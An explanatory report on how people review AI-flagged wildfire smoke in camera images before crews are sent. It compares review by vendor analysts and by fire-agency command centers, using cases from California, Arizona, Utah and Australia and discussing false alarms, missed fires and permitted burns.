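# Human Review of AI Wildfire Smoke Detections Before Dispatch

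## How a flagged camera frame becomes a dispatch decision

Wildfire smoke detection systems use software to search images from cameras on mountaintops and towers for smoke, so that fires can be found early, if possible before anyone calls 911. In most deployments, a person reviews what the software flags and decides whether it is smoke. That person or someone else then decides whether to send firefighters. Leland O'Driscoll, whose Oregon Hazards Lab manages cameras in Oregon and Washington, said in Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* that operators still check the software's alerts before crews leave.

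Software flagged the Diamond Fire in Arizona on an afternoon in March 2026, when it marked something that resembled smoke on a camera feed from the Coconino National Forest. Analysts checked that it was not cloud or dust, then told the state forestry agency and Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric utility, which owned the camera. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres. This account comes from *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. The article does not explain how anyone located the smoke or who sent the crews. The 7 acres are also weak evidence of what the camera contributed, because nobody can know how large the fire would have grown after a later call.

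### From image to dispatch

Six steps lie between the camera and the fire engine: image, flag, review, location, confirmed alert and dispatch.

The images come from rotating cameras. Each of the more than 1,200 cameras in the University of California San Diego's ALERTCalifornia network turns full circle every two minutes and takes 12 photographs per turn, as Rogers reported in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*. Pano AI, the San Francisco company that supplies APS, advertises a full panorama every minute on its product page, *PANO RAPID DETECT*.

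A flag is the mark the software puts on a frame it classifies as showing smoke, before any person has looked at it. The mark is typically a rectangle around the suspected plume. In KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires faster*, an intelligence officer in Riverside, California, zoomed in on one of these red boxes and said it "needs a second set of eyes". Many people in the field call a flag an "alert", which is confusing because they also use that word for the message sent after someone has checked the frame.

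The reviewer is whoever accepts or rejects the flag, regardless of employer. Reviewers can see more than the flagged frame. Davidson's *AI tech aims to improve wildfire alert time* reports that Pano AI's analysts also watch time-lapse footage, presumably because movement helps to tell a plume from a passing cloud. Getting that footage takes at least one more rotation of the camera. EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, describes the fastest possible case in *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2021), its report on a pilot of Pano AI's system. One rotation shows no smoke, the next one a minute later produces a flag, and an analyst confirms it on the rotation after that.

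Then someone has to place the smoke on a map. A single camera gives only a bearing, the direction of the smoke, and the fire could be anywhere along that line. Bearings from two or more cameras can be used to triangulate the smoke, which is where the lines cross. This work can also start before review. ALERTCalifornia attaches an estimated location and a percentage of certainty to the flag, so the reviewer starts with a rough position and corrects it.

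A confirmed alert is a flag that a reviewer has accepted as smoke and passed on to people who can respond. Dispatch is the separate decision to send crews, engines or aircraft.

### Three ways to arrange the review

The reviewer may work at a vendor monitoring center or an emergency command center. The company selling the detection service runs the monitoring center, which may be a room or a remote team. The command center is the fire agency's own dispatch center, which also takes emergency calls. Some flags pass through both.

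| Arrangement | Who sees the flag first | Who can send crews |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor review | The vendor's analysts | The fire agency that receives the confirmed alert |
| Agency review | Staff at the agency's command center | The same command center, sometimes the same officer |
| Vendor review, then agency review | The vendor's analysts | The fire agency, after its own staff have checked |

California's state fire agency, CAL FIRE, reviews flagged camera frames itself. All 21 of its command centers receive them in real time, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*. Agency spokesman Ryan Grebe said in Government Technology's *AI Cameras Detected, Called in Fire Alert Before 911* that a trained officer there looks at the feed, decides whether it shows a fire and dispatches if it does.

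In Arizona, Pano AI's staff are the first to review every flag, customers get a text message, and local agencies decide how to respond, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *On the watch for Arizona wildfires* (2026). A few false alarms have still reached the state's dispatch center in Phoenix, which a second reviewer could catch. The state forestry department describes a second look. When a flag comes in, "we start looking", its deputy director of operations, Russ Shumate, said in a report by Howard Fischer in the Arizona Daily Star (2026).

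An alert gets a second review if the dispatcher checks the camera feed before sending a crew. Dispatchers can do this because dispatch centers have access to the utility's live feeds, according to APS's *Extra Eyes*. A dispatcher who sends an engine based only on the text message relies on the vendor's review. Analysts certainly gave the Diamond Fire detection a vendor-style review, but the published account does not make clear whether anyone at an agency also checked it before crews left.

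Pacific Gas and Electric has its own Hazard Awareness Warning Center in San Ramon, California, where analysts verify threats before dispatching crews, according to Scientific American's *Can AI stop wildfires before they start?*. A utility can also respond in ways a fire agency cannot, such as cutting power to a line.

### Why a person is there at all

So few camera images show a fire that even a low error rate can produce far more false flags than real ones. ALERTCalifornia's system processes more than 7 million images a day, according to Microsoft. It flagged about 3,600 wildfire incidents over a recent 12 months, or about ten a day, according to a CAL FIRE figure reported by Security Today (2026). If the software wrongly flagged one smoke-free image in every 10,000, a hypothetical rate, it would produce about 700 false flags a day, or seventy for each real fire. These would represent fewer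 separate incidents, since one bank of fog can trigger flags on many frames in a row, but false flags would still outnumber fires until the error rate fell to about one in 700,000.

The errors also tend to come from things that look like smoke, usually fog, dust and cloud. Rogers reported that the developers of the Californian software had to train it to ignore steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field in Sonoma County. In the 2021 pilot, Pano AI's analysts also screened out industrial smoke.

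If developers set the software to flag only what is close to certain, it would miss more fires. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tested two small detection models on a general collection of fire and smoke images, with the alarm threshold set to catch 95% of the images containing fire or smoke. The models caught more than 99% of the images that showed flames and smoke together, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone, which is mostly what an early-warning camera has to work with. Higher targets brought many more false alarms, because some images are too hard to classify correctly at any threshold.

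Several of the false alarms in the study came from fixed hillside cameras, where a model had marked a small spot near the horizon. The researchers could not tell whether some of those spots were distant smoke that nobody had labelled, so false-alarm counts in general may include a few real fires.

Pano AI has chosen the sensitive setting. John Gale, its head of US government affairs, told The Arizona Republic, in an article the Arizona Daily Star carried, that the software flags "things that may or may not be smoke" because the company does not want to miss anything. Analysts make that setting tolerable, because without them every doubtful detection would go to a dispatcher who also has emergency calls to answer.

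### What can go right and wrong

Between them, the software and the reviewer can produce five outcomes.

| Outcome | What is in view | Software | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct confirmation | A fire | Flags it | Accepts the flag |
| False alarm | No fire | Flags something else | Accepts the flag |
| Correct dismissal | No fire, or one that needs no response | Flags it | Rejects the flag |
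| Wrongful dismissal | A fire that needs a response | Flags it | Rejects the flag |
| Software miss | A fire visible to a camera | Does not flag it | Never sees it |

The table counts false alarms after review. People also count them before review, when every flag without a fire is a false alarm, and the two counts can differ greatly. In the 2021 pilot, the false positive rate fell from about 1.6% in late July to 0.37% in early October, while the 50-odd wildfire alerts that utilities received were "above 90%" accurate. The false positive rate seems to describe the software, and the accuracy figure the finished service. Both can be correct, even though 90% accuracy would mean about five false alarms among fifty alerts, a far larger share than 0.37%.

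Misses have a similar problem. EPRI's *Smoke Detection Cameras* explains that the industry states accuracy as false positives and false negatives. A false negative for the whole service may mean either that the software missed the smoke or that a reviewer wrongly dismissed a detection. Software misses call for better software or camera placement, while wrongful dismissals call for better reviewing.

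Reviewers can reject the software's flags, but they cannot recover fires it missed. If the software flags a share *s* of the fires its cameras can capture, and reviewers accept a share *r* of those, then *s* × *r* of the fires lead to a confirmed alert. This share cannot exceed *s*, however good the reviewers are. If the software flags 92 of 100 fires and reviewers accept 95% of those, about 87 lead to a confirmed alert. The same reviewers may also reject nearly all of the false flags. If a second reviewer must also accept each flag, the share is multiplied by that reviewer's acceptance rate for real fires. There will be fewer false alarms, but one more opportunity to dismiss a real fire.

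Reviewers can get around this limit indirectly. They make it practical to run the software at a more sensitive setting, which raises *s*. Their decisions also help train the software, according to ALERTCalifornia founder Neal Driscoll in the Los Angeles Times. But neither effect helps with a current fire that the software has not flagged.

A reviewer may have no sign that the software has missed smoke. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 224 camera frames from 17 recent fires, half with smoke and half clear. Given only the frame, the models wrongly reported smoke in at most 2.4% of the clear frames, but they found it in only 51% to 64% of the smoke frames. With a reference frame for comparison, they found it in 55% to 74%, and false reports rose to as much as 6% of the clear frames. These are not the models used with mountaintop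 cameras, so the rates do not carry over to working systems, but the pattern of few false reports and many misses could. A reviewer for such a system would see a short queue with few mistakes and would probably think well of the software.

Other fires go undetected because no camera can see them. Smoke has to rise into a camera's line of sight, and a fire at the bottom of a canyon may not be visible. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), which argues for drones, estimates that ALERTCalifornia's cameras would have caught 49.8% of 817 California ignitions in 2024 if they had detected every fire within 10 kilometers. With a range of 32 kilometers, which the researchers consider optimistic, the figure rises to 92.8%. Both figures are upper bounds because the model assumes perfect detection within range.

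### Smoke that needs no crews

A reviewer can correctly identify smoke but misjudge whether it needs a response. The smoke may be real but come from a permitted burn, for example. Shumate's first example of a flag that is not the start of a forest fire was a prescribed fire, which land managers light on purpose to clear fuel.

On March 19, 2026, the same month as the Diamond Fire, Coconino National Forest's *Prescribed burns planned across Coconino NF next week* (2026) announced burns around Flagstaff, including one at the base of Mount Elden. Four days later, forest staff postponed several of them, including the one at Mount Elden, because of unseasonably warm and dry weather, according to the forest's *Weekly prescribed fire plans modified due to weather* (2026). A reviewer who saw smoke near Mount Elden that week and had read only the first notice would have had good reason to dismiss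 a wildfire as the planned burn. Davidson recounts that dispatchers near Lake Tahoe made this kind of mistake in 2007, without cameras, when they took smoke reported by 911 callers for a controlled burn and the wildfire destroyed 254 homes.

The image isn't enough to answer the second question, which also requires a current list of burns, the weather, a map of what lies downwind, and some idea of which crews are free. Crews are often unavailable. In 2023, the national center that allocates them could not fill nearly three in ten requests, according to Davidson. Even when a detection is correct, someone must still decide whether to send help at once, keep watching or consider evacuation, as Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND pointed out in the Los Angeles Times.

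The two questions also aren't split cleanly between vendor and agency. Pano AI's analysts already sort smoke that can wait from fires that will need several agencies from the start, so they make part of the judgment about response before they alert the agency. In the 2021 pilot, utility staff had to decide which confirmed incidents to monitor until they ended and which to escalate.

### What each kind of evidence can show

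Operating documents and staff accounts describe who should look at a flag and what that person may do next. Most come from the companies that sell the service and the agencies that use it, and they contain little about how often anyone is wrong. Geometry and accuracy tests measure how far a computed location can be from the fire. This distance matters a great deal to an engine crew on a forest road, but a precise location doesn't rule out a false alarm.

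Operating records show the number of flags and confirmed alerts and the minutes taken. A log of flags doesn't include fires the software missed. It does include fires that a reviewer wrongly dismissed, but they can't be distinguished from thousands of other rejections unless someone later matches them with fire reports. Field trials start from fires the testers already know about, so they can count what the system or the reviewer missed, but they usually cover a small number of fires in one type of landscape.

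Experiments on people can isolate causes. They can test for the prevalence effect, in which inspectors miss targets more often when targets are rare, and for automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for themselves. Participants often inspect something other than smoke, so the results apply to wildfire reviewers by analogy.

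Investigations, court cases and contracts show, sometimes minute by minute, how a particular fire got no response and who was held responsible. They exist because something went badly wrong or because someone feared it would, so they cannot be used to estimate how often fires get no response.

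## Review at vendor monitoring centers: company documents and customer accounts

Pano AI runs a monitoring center called the Pano Intelligence Center 24 hours a day, year-round. Most public descriptions of it come from the company's web pages and sales slides, or from customers' press releases that repeat the company's wording.

In May 2026 the company's chief executive, Sonia Kastner, said that a person reviews every alert before it goes out because agencies already fighting fires midseason don't want false alarms (KBIA, *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West*, 2026). She recalled that in its early days the company mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke.

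Pano AI's product page, *Early wildfire detection and intelligence for rapid response*, goes further and promises human review of "every detection". This is a stronger claim than human review of every alert sent, because software could discard some flags before anyone looked at them. Something like this may happen in Australia. Mike Lawson, chief operating officer of SFM, a forestry company that uses Pano AI's cameras, wrote in *AI Camera Technology for Bushfire Detection* that the system learns to recognize industrial sources such as factories so that they don't cause alerts again. If the software filters out a factory's smoke before review, analysts save time, but they might never see a fire that starts next to the factory.

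### What the analyst looks at

The software searches the images for smoke by day and heat at night. Co-founder Arvind Satyam explained in Tracy's *Eyes in the Sky* (2025) that the camera can then zoom in on a detection before an analyst reviews the image. The cameras have a 30x optical zoom, and the company says using it doesn't interrupt the panorama, so the search continues elsewhere during a closer look at one plume.

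Some leads come from outside the cameras. In *Introducing Pano*, a company slide deck for wildland fire managers, Williams describes how an algorithm from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, finds hot spots in satellite images, which the camera stations then confirm. The slides also list 911 calls among the data feeds.

This makes the company's detection counts harder to interpret. Boise State Public Radio's *AI technology expands in the Mountain West to reduce wildfires* (2026) reports that Pano AI says it detected 725 US wildfires in 2025, and that Satyam claimed it was the first to report roughly half of them. The other half may include fires that analysts were already looking for because someone had called 911, and a reviewer's job is much easier when they already know where the fire is.

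Besides the usual clouds and dust, analysts dismiss some farming activity that looks like smoke. Lawson gives the example of lime, a white powder that farmers spread on fields. It can pass for smoke in a single frame, but over several frames analysts can see that it is thin, moves sideways and soon disappears.

After confirming that the smoke is real, the analyst decides whether to report it. Analysts pass on what they consider "actionable", according to The Aspen Times' *Carbondale firefighters latest to sign on to AI cameras*. Kastner told Davidson that the analysts' sorting by severity lets the worst fires "rise above the noise" when an agency is short of crews. To inform these decisions, the company's platform shows the weather, fire-danger warnings and the position of power lines and other assets. But neither the product page nor the slides give a threshold, such as a wind speed or a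 distance to the nearest house, so customers have no standard for checking an analyst's judgment.

### What the fire agency receives

The company sends a confirmed alert to all its response partners at once, by text message, email or both. The alert links to video of the smoke. It also gives the plume's latitude and longitude if the software could triangulate it, or a bearing line on a map if not.

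Often a utility pays for the cameras, and fire agencies in the area use them and receive these alerts free of charge. More than 1,600 people at public agencies have access, according to Pano AI's *Actionable intelligence for safer, faster decision-making*.

The North Summit Fire District in Utah has this kind of access, to cameras that the utility Rocky Mountain Power pays for. On July 17, 2026, a camera on Lewis Peak picked up a smoldering fire started by lightning, and crews put it out. Battalion Chief Tyler Rowser said in KPCW's *AI lookout helps North Summit quickly extinguish lightning-caused fire* (2026) that he had been in his office most of the day and had seen no smoke from that direction. The county sheriff's office gets alerts from the same station. Alerting everyone at once is quick, but it doesn't settle who responds, and Rowser described getting on the phone to work out where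 the fire was and whom to send.

In the Texas Panhandle, Pano AI notifies the 911 call center, according to Xcel Energy, the utility that uses the cameras there. For its Wisconsin cameras, Xcel Energy lists local fire agencies as well as dispatch centers. This difference could matter at night, because a 911 center always has someone on duty who can send an engine, while a fire chief who gets a text message has to wake up and read it.

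The City of Austin buys the same company's service, which sends alerts to the electric utility, Austin Energy, and to local fire departments. The city's press release describes this alerting as automatic and doesn't mention analysts, so someone who read only the release would conclude that no person was involved.

### What customers pay for

The usual price is about $50,000 a year, but published accounts differ on what that covers. The Los Angeles Times and Davidson report it as per camera, Boise State Public Radio as per site, and The Aspen Times as per station, which is a pair of cameras.

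Austin's contract suggests that the price is per station. *Council OKs contract for new AI wildfire tool* (Clifton, 2023) reported that the city council approved up to $3,225,600 over five years. The city later installed 13 "360-degree cameras", so the maximum works out to about $49,600 a year for each. In Utah, each camera in a pair covers only half the horizon, so each of Austin's 360-degree units is probably a pair.

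The fee includes the analysts' work, and the company doesn't quote a separate price for review, so a fire agency can't easily compare the cost with that of using its own staff. Mike Wagner, deputy chief of the fire district in Carbondale, Colorado, wondered whether $50,000 would be better spent on a camera or on one person in a truck who could go and look. A private donor eventually agreed to cover $40,000 a year and help raise the rest.

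Public purchasing documents might be expected to spell out how fast and how well the vendor must review. One of the more detailed is City of Rancho Palos Verdes' *Wildfire Detection Services* (2021), a request for proposals from a coastal city in Los Angeles County. The city wanted:

- 24-hour coverage of its canyons and open spaces
- confirmation of a fire "within the first minutes"
- automatic notification of fire authorities and other agencies
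- a system that could tell false alerts apart, so that first responders would not have to respond to them

The city's requirements didn't specify a number of minutes, a limit on false alarms, or qualifications for the people confirming detections. The city asked for "automatic detection verification" and didn't require human review, so a vendor with no analysts could have bid.

The city council later approved a five-year agreement with Pano AI for round-the-clock monitoring, according to the City of Rancho Palos Verdes. At the time of the council's earlier debate, the company claimed on its website that its cameras usually caught fires within four to five minutes, according to Government Technology's *California city moves to install wildfire detection cameras*. To make such a figure enforceable, a contract would have to define when the clock starts (when smoke becomes visible or when the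 software flags it) and when it stops (when an analyst confirms the smoke or when the alert arrives).

### What the 2021 pilot found

The utility pilot that EPRI reported is more informative, because it included test fires with a known start. Portland General Electric had two camera stations and Pacific Gas and Electric had access to 13. Running its November 2021 software, Pano AI's system detected 60% of the test fires within four minutes of the smoke becoming visible and 85% within ten. EPRI doesn't say whether the remaining 15% took longer or went undetected.

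It's also unclear whether those times include human review. EPRI describes the Intelligence Center as applying machine learning to data from all 23 of the company's stations to confirm smoke and assess its risk, but doesn't separate what people did there from what software did. If the times were measured only until the software flagged smoke, an analyst's confirmation would have added at least another minute, the time of one camera rotation.

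The utilities found the location feature useful because seeing smoke on a map next to their power lines helped staff decide whether to investigate further or cut power to a circuit. The project also set out to demonstrate how accurate the locations were, but the published report calls them accurate without giving an error in meters or miles. The project planned to measure false negatives as well, but the report gives no count of them.

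The cameras could see smoke about 25 miles away on a clear day, but Pano AI recommended placing stations about 10 miles apart so that their views would overlap enough for triangulation. If a customer spreads stations out to save money, the analyst may have only a bearing to send with a confirmed alert.

### A second vendor's design

Ranadive, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a similar arrangement in *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires*. All of them worked for Alchera, another company whose smoke detection system is used in the United States, or for its affiliate Alchera X. Their software sends each detection to a human operator, and first responders hear about it only if the operator confirms it. The researchers describe this review as their current way of handling false positives, which they hoped to reduce with more training data.

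The model's test results show why its detections needed human review. On 41,134 validation images, it found 89.6% of those with wildfire smoke and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the others. More than a quarter of the validation images contained smoke, a far higher share than a mountaintop camera would record. If only one image in 1,000 showed smoke, the same error rates would produce more than 80 false flags for every correct one.

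The researchers also followed the system through June and July 2022, when they counted 869 smoke events. The model detected 60.5% of them within a minute of the smoke starting, 86.9% within five minutes, and all of them eventually. The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers compiled the list of events. If some events were listed because the system detected them, those events were certain to count as detected.

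On average, the model was 2 minutes and 57 seconds faster than a human operator. But responders still had to wait for an operator to confirm the flag, which would use up part of that lead. The researchers did not publish how long operators took to review flags or how many real fires they rejected, the two figures a fire agency would most want to know about this design.

### Burn season in Australia

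Lawson's slides include a customer's count of the alerts that arrived after the vendor's review, which is rare in this material. They cover the Green Triangle, a plantation region on the border of South Australia and Victoria, where 15 cameras monitor more than 1.7 million hectares. A person verifies each fire before the service alerts forest managers and firefighters.

Between December 2023 and March 2024, the service sent 97 alerts, less than one a day. Of these, 54 were for confirmed fires, 40 of them unplanned. The other 43 alerts (44%) had passed human review but were not linked to a confirmed fire. Some may have been for real smoke that nobody traced to its source. Still, the confirmed share of 56% is far below the accuracy of more than 90% in EPRI's pilot, which is a reason not to treat the pilot's figure as typical.

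After the planned burns began, the service sent 1,608 alerts from March 21 to April 30, about 39 a day, almost all of them for fires that people had lit on purpose. The alerts were accurate as smoke detections, and Lawson counts them that way, but recipients had difficulty picking out unplanned fires among them, and he reports "message fatigue".

Lawson's list of upcoming features included geofencing, which limits alerts by area, and burn-permit details on the map. The permit details would help with this problem directly if somebody keeps them up to date.

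Customers are still willing to use the system. The South Australian Government's *AI-powered bushfire detection system switched on ahead of fire danger season* (2026) reports that cameras on the state's side of the region detected nearly 90 unplanned fires in three seasons, but it doesn't give the total number of alerts. The government has now added a camera at Mount Crawford, near Adelaide, where plantations, farms and houses are close together. Analysts will probably see more smoke from everyday activity there than over remote plantations.

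### Specialists far away

The main argument for vendor review is that checking the flags is someone's whole job. Angie Lane, a manager at Washington State's Department of Natural Resources, told Davidson that the service lets dispatchers concentrate on dispatching and do less "intelligence gathering." The benefit is larger for a small fire district, which could never keep someone at a screen all night.

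Pooling also gives analysts more experience. An analyst who works for one county may see a handful of real fires a year, while one who covers 17 states sees many more, along with each region's dust and fog. Because the Australian fire season falls in the northern winter, a company serving both countries could keep its analysts in practice all year. The advantage of pooling shrinks on days when several regions have bad fire weather at once and their flags arrive in the same queue.

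The distant analyst does not know who is burning what. Rowser said that in the district's first year with the cameras, people had reported most fires before a camera detected them, and that some alerts were for farmers and ranchers burning on their own land. A local dispatcher might recognize the ranch or have the rancher's burn notice.

Analysts' lack of local knowledge can sometimes help. Dispatchers dismissed the 2007 fire near Lake Tahoe because they thought it was a controlled burn they knew about. An analyst who had never heard of the burn would have been more likely to pass the smoke on. Lack of local knowledge should therefore lead mostly to unnecessary alerts, which do less harm than a dismissed fire, at least until there are so many that recipients start to ignore them. Vendor review seems well suited to remote country, where few people are around to call 911, but doubtful for farmland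 in burn season unless the analysts can see the burn permits.

The handover to the agency also takes time, because after the analyst has finished, someone there has to notice the message, look at the images and decide what to send. Some agencies make good use of this step. Rick Balentine, the fire chief in Aspen, Colorado, said that the images sometimes let him send a single command vehicle up a long valley where he would once have sent a full fire truck. Sonoma County, California, has made the agency's check a formal second stage of review.

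Baker's *Early Wildfire Detection, Tactical Intelligence, and Prescribed Fire Applications for Arizona* includes a company account of the Bear Creek Fire in Colorado. The cameras detected smoke at 9:10 one morning in June 2024, and Douglas County began its response at 9:54, using a helicopter crew because no vehicle could reach the site. The fire was then a quarter of an acre, and crews stopped it at 3 acres. The timeline includes a confirmation step between detection and response but doesn't list its time. If the analyst confirmed the smoke within a few minutes, most of the 44 minutes passed after the vendor's review.

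## Review at fire agency command centers: procedures and dispatchers' accounts

At a fire agency's command center, the person who confirms the smoke can often send the engines too. Nobody has to notice a vendor's message first, as someone in Douglas County had to on the morning of the Bear Creek Fire. But the same room answers emergency calls, so staff must divide their attention between those calls and the AI's flags. CAL FIRE has reviewed detections this way since 2023. Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, had earlier tried a similar arrangement with different software.

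### Inside CAL FIRE's command centers

An operator in each CAL FIRE command center used to turn the cameras remotely to look for smoke. Kauffman reports in *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection* that some centers had more than 20 cameras. Marcus Hernandez, deputy chief of the agency's Office of Wildfire Technology, said that even several operators couldn't have caught everything.

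Fire agencies often used the cameras only after someone had called 911. *CAL FIRE Taps into Artificial Intelligence to Detect Fires Faster* (Callahan and Gauer, 2023) quotes Mike Marcucci, chief of CAL FIRE's Sonoma-Lake-Napa unit, on what used to happen after a call: "we would have to spin the cameras to the area".

Six CAL FIRE units tested the software in the summer of 2023, and the agency limited access to authorized and trained users. All 21 command centers had it by September, according to the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*. The document lists reducing fatigue among "watchstanders", the people on duty at the screens, as one of the program's aims.

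Several accounts together give this procedure:

1. The software draws a red box around the suspected smoke and adds a percentage of certainty and an estimated location.
2. A trained watchstander vets the flag and confirms or rejects it, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *CENIC Awards AI Fire-Detection Tool an “Innovations in Networking” Award*. KESQ reports that reviewers also draw on other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and people on the ground.
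3. A fire captain or communications operator decides what to send, as Marcucci explained in KTVU's *Cal Fire tests AI program for fighting wildfires*.
4. Someone enters the incident into the dispatch system, which the camera software did not do by itself when Kauffman spoke to the staff in 2023.

The watchstander and the captain may be the same person, since CAL FIRE's spokesman described a single officer doing both jobs.

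Confirmed alerts can also reach officers outside the command center. Just before 3 a.m. one night in the summer of 2023, a text message woke Scott Slumpff, a CAL FIRE battalion chief, saying that an "anomaly has been confirmed in your area of interest". Crews left within minutes and stopped a fire on Mount Laguna, in San Diego County, at 10 feet by 10 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?*. The word "confirmed" suggests that someone had accepted the AI's detection before the text was sent.

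Kauffman describes the percentage as the software's confidence that it has found an unwanted fire. It more likely measures confidence that the box contains smoke, as a similar percentage did in Sonoma County's system, because the software works from images and a farmer's permitted burn produces smoke like any other fire. Kauffman adds that officials use the percentage to gauge how quickly the software is learning, but a watchstander can't learn from that how low a score has to be before it's safe to ignore.

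Hernandez said in 2023 that the software needed help at night, with clouds and with smudges, and that it sometimes mistook morning fog or dust from trucks for smoke. In the first two months, it alerted the agency to 128 incidents before any 911 call, and 77 of them were fires. The figures don't show whether watchstanders rejected the other 51 in seconds or engine crews drove out to look, which would have taken much more time.

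### The fire near Auburn

At 2:33 a.m. on July 6, 2025, the software flagged a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at CAL FIRE's Grass Valley command center verified the flag and sent engines, and crews put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 feet by 30 feet. Brian York, the agency's deputy chief for fire intelligence, told Rogers that the fire was "a perfect example" of one that gets no attention because crews catch it small.

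This case is the simplest form of the arrangement, with one center doing both the review and the dispatch. Rogers gives the time of the flag but no times for the confirmation, the dispatch or the crews' arrival, so we can't tell how fast the review was or compare the case with the 44 minutes at Bear Creek.

The hour probably helped. Grass Valley handles more than 85,000 emergency calls a year, according to Kauffman, or about one every six minutes, but calls are presumably much rarer at 2:33 a.m. Few people are awake to see smoke at that hour. The Mount Laguna fire also started in the middle of the night. Reviewing a flag is harder on a windy afternoon when several callers are on the line about another fire, and CAL FIRE's officials haven't given reporters a comparable example from those conditions.

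### Sonoma County's pilot

In March 2021, Sonoma County gave a $300,000 contract to Alchera, the South Korean company whose staff later published the test results described above. A federal grant covered three quarters of the cost.

According to PublicCEO, the county planned for monitoring to begin on May 1. An officer would receive each alert by email or text and confirm or deny that it showed smoke. Training would continue until November, when the system would be able to "direct alerts without human intervention". Alchera would keep adjusting for false positives and false negatives until February 2023. The county would then evaluate the program with CAL FIRE and REDCOM, the county's fire and ambulance dispatch center.

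Flags went through two reviews. According to Route Fifty's *AI sifts through video data to spot fires*, an Alchera employee first checked that the software had found smoke and not fog or steam. The company then sent the latitude and longitude to REDCOM, where an alarm sounded. Dispatchers looked at the area through at least two cameras to triangulate the smoke, and sent crews if needed. Only dispatchers could act on an alert, but the messages also went to about 32 email addresses and phone numbers at fire departments, the county's emergency management department and CAL FIRE.

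Claims Journal's *California County Hopes Artificial Intelligence Can Mitigate Wildfire Risk* explains that dispatchers also trained the software by answering "yes" or "no" to each detection. CAL FIRE's staff later trained their own system with the same kind of answer. The right answer is unclear when smoke comes from a permitted burn, because the smoke is real but there is no fire to fight. Dispatchers who answered "no" to these burns would be training the software to overlook real smoke.

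Permitted burns were the first problem the county ran into. It switched the software on in mid-March, earlier than planned, when the county's vineyards burn their debris. It got 16 reports of smoke that day, all from permitted burns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can artificial intelligence combat wildfires?* (2021). Sam Wallis, then the county's alert and warning manager, gave the number as 18. The alerts rang the phones of almost all the local fire chiefs. Wallis compared the software to "a golden retriever on Adderall" in a January 2026 talk covered by Sebastopol Times' *Which is better at detecting wildfires*.

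The county stopped the alerts and waited until May 1, when burning was no longer allowed. An Alchera employee could not have prevented the problem by looking more closely, because the smoke was real.

After the restart, the developers improved the dispatchers' side of the system by adding audible alerts and a data dashboard, according to Scientific American's *AI Could Spot Wildfires Faster Than Humans*. When the software detected smoke, the screen on REDCOM's media wall turned red. Steam from the Geysers still triggered a false alert at least once, although Bow Rodgers, who ran Alchera's US business, had told Claims Journal that the software would have no problem telling geyser steam from smoke.

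In May, dispatchers sent 14 responses to fires that the software had detected. KT McNulty, REDCOM's executive director, told ABC7 News soon afterwards that the center had logged roughly 60 alerts in one week. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most alerts led to no response of their own. Some were presumably false alarms that Alchera's check had missed. Others may have been for fires that someone had already reported.

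The software sometimes detected a fire before the first 911 call, once by 10 minutes, but Wallis later estimated that callers were first in 90% to 95% of cases. He said this was mostly because people start most fires and then call for help themselves. In a valley, a neighbor may also call before the smoke is high enough for a camera to see.

CAL FIRE has had better results. The agency learned of 38% of the fires its cameras detected in 2024 before any call came in. Both results could be right, because the state's software is newer and its cameras cover large areas with far fewer people than Sonoma's wine valleys.

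It's unclear whether Sonoma County ever reached the stage of alerts without human intervention. That phrase could mean that the software would alert dispatchers without a check by Alchera, or that nobody would confirm the smoke before fire departments heard of it. A few weeks after the restart, Wallis told Scientific American only that he hoped for consistently dependable information by November. In his 2026 talk, he said the dispatcher was responsible for turning the cameras, looking at the fire and deciding whether to send an engine. Coverage of the talk mentions no period when alerts bypassed that step, although Wallis wasn't speaking in an official capacity and was looking back over several years.

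The county stopped using the software in 2023, when the funding ran out. Wallis said that he and his colleagues told the state about their experience, and that the state replied, in effect, that it would try anyway.

### Deciding what to send

After confirming smoke, a dispatcher still has to find out whether the fire was set intentionally. Sonoma County dealt with intentional burns by keeping the software off for the rest of the burn season. This spared fire chiefs the interruptions on their phones, but it also meant that the software couldn't have caught a burn that got out of control in April. A dispatcher could do better by checking the permit records for a burn at that place on that day. A match shows only that someone has permission to burn there, so the dispatcher might also phone the permit holder or keep a camera on the plume.

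In *The first five minutes*, a Microsoft article about ALERTCalifornia, Mori (2026) writes that dispatchers send crews the live camera feed so that crews know before they leave whether they are going to a prescribed burn or a wildfire. The feed must help crews plan their route and anticipate how the fire will behave. It seems less useful for telling a prescribed burn from a wildfire, because early smoke from either can look the same and the records that would settle the question are at the dispatch center.

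Wallis said that emergency callers often describe a fire as "here" or "over there", and that the camera network's real value was in confirming and locating fires. When a call comes first, the dispatcher turns a camera toward the area, but when a flag comes first, the dispatcher has to work out whether any call matches it. If there is a matching call, engines may already be on the way and the image adds detail. Otherwise the image may be the only evidence of the fire. A dispatcher who mistook a second fire for the one already reported would send nothing to it.

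The size of the response is a separate choice. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, says that early confirmation lets operations chiefs decide how much to send, whether to attack from the air, and whether they can just monitor the fire. As a middle option, an agency can send a single vehicle to look, as Aspen's fire chief sometimes does.

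A command center can also add to a response already under way. Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's intelligence chief, said in Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) that staff who see a large fire on camera can request more resources, which in effect makes them the fire's first supervisors. They have to judge the size themselves. When Kauffman wrote about the system in 2023, the system's software could not determine a fire's size or direction.

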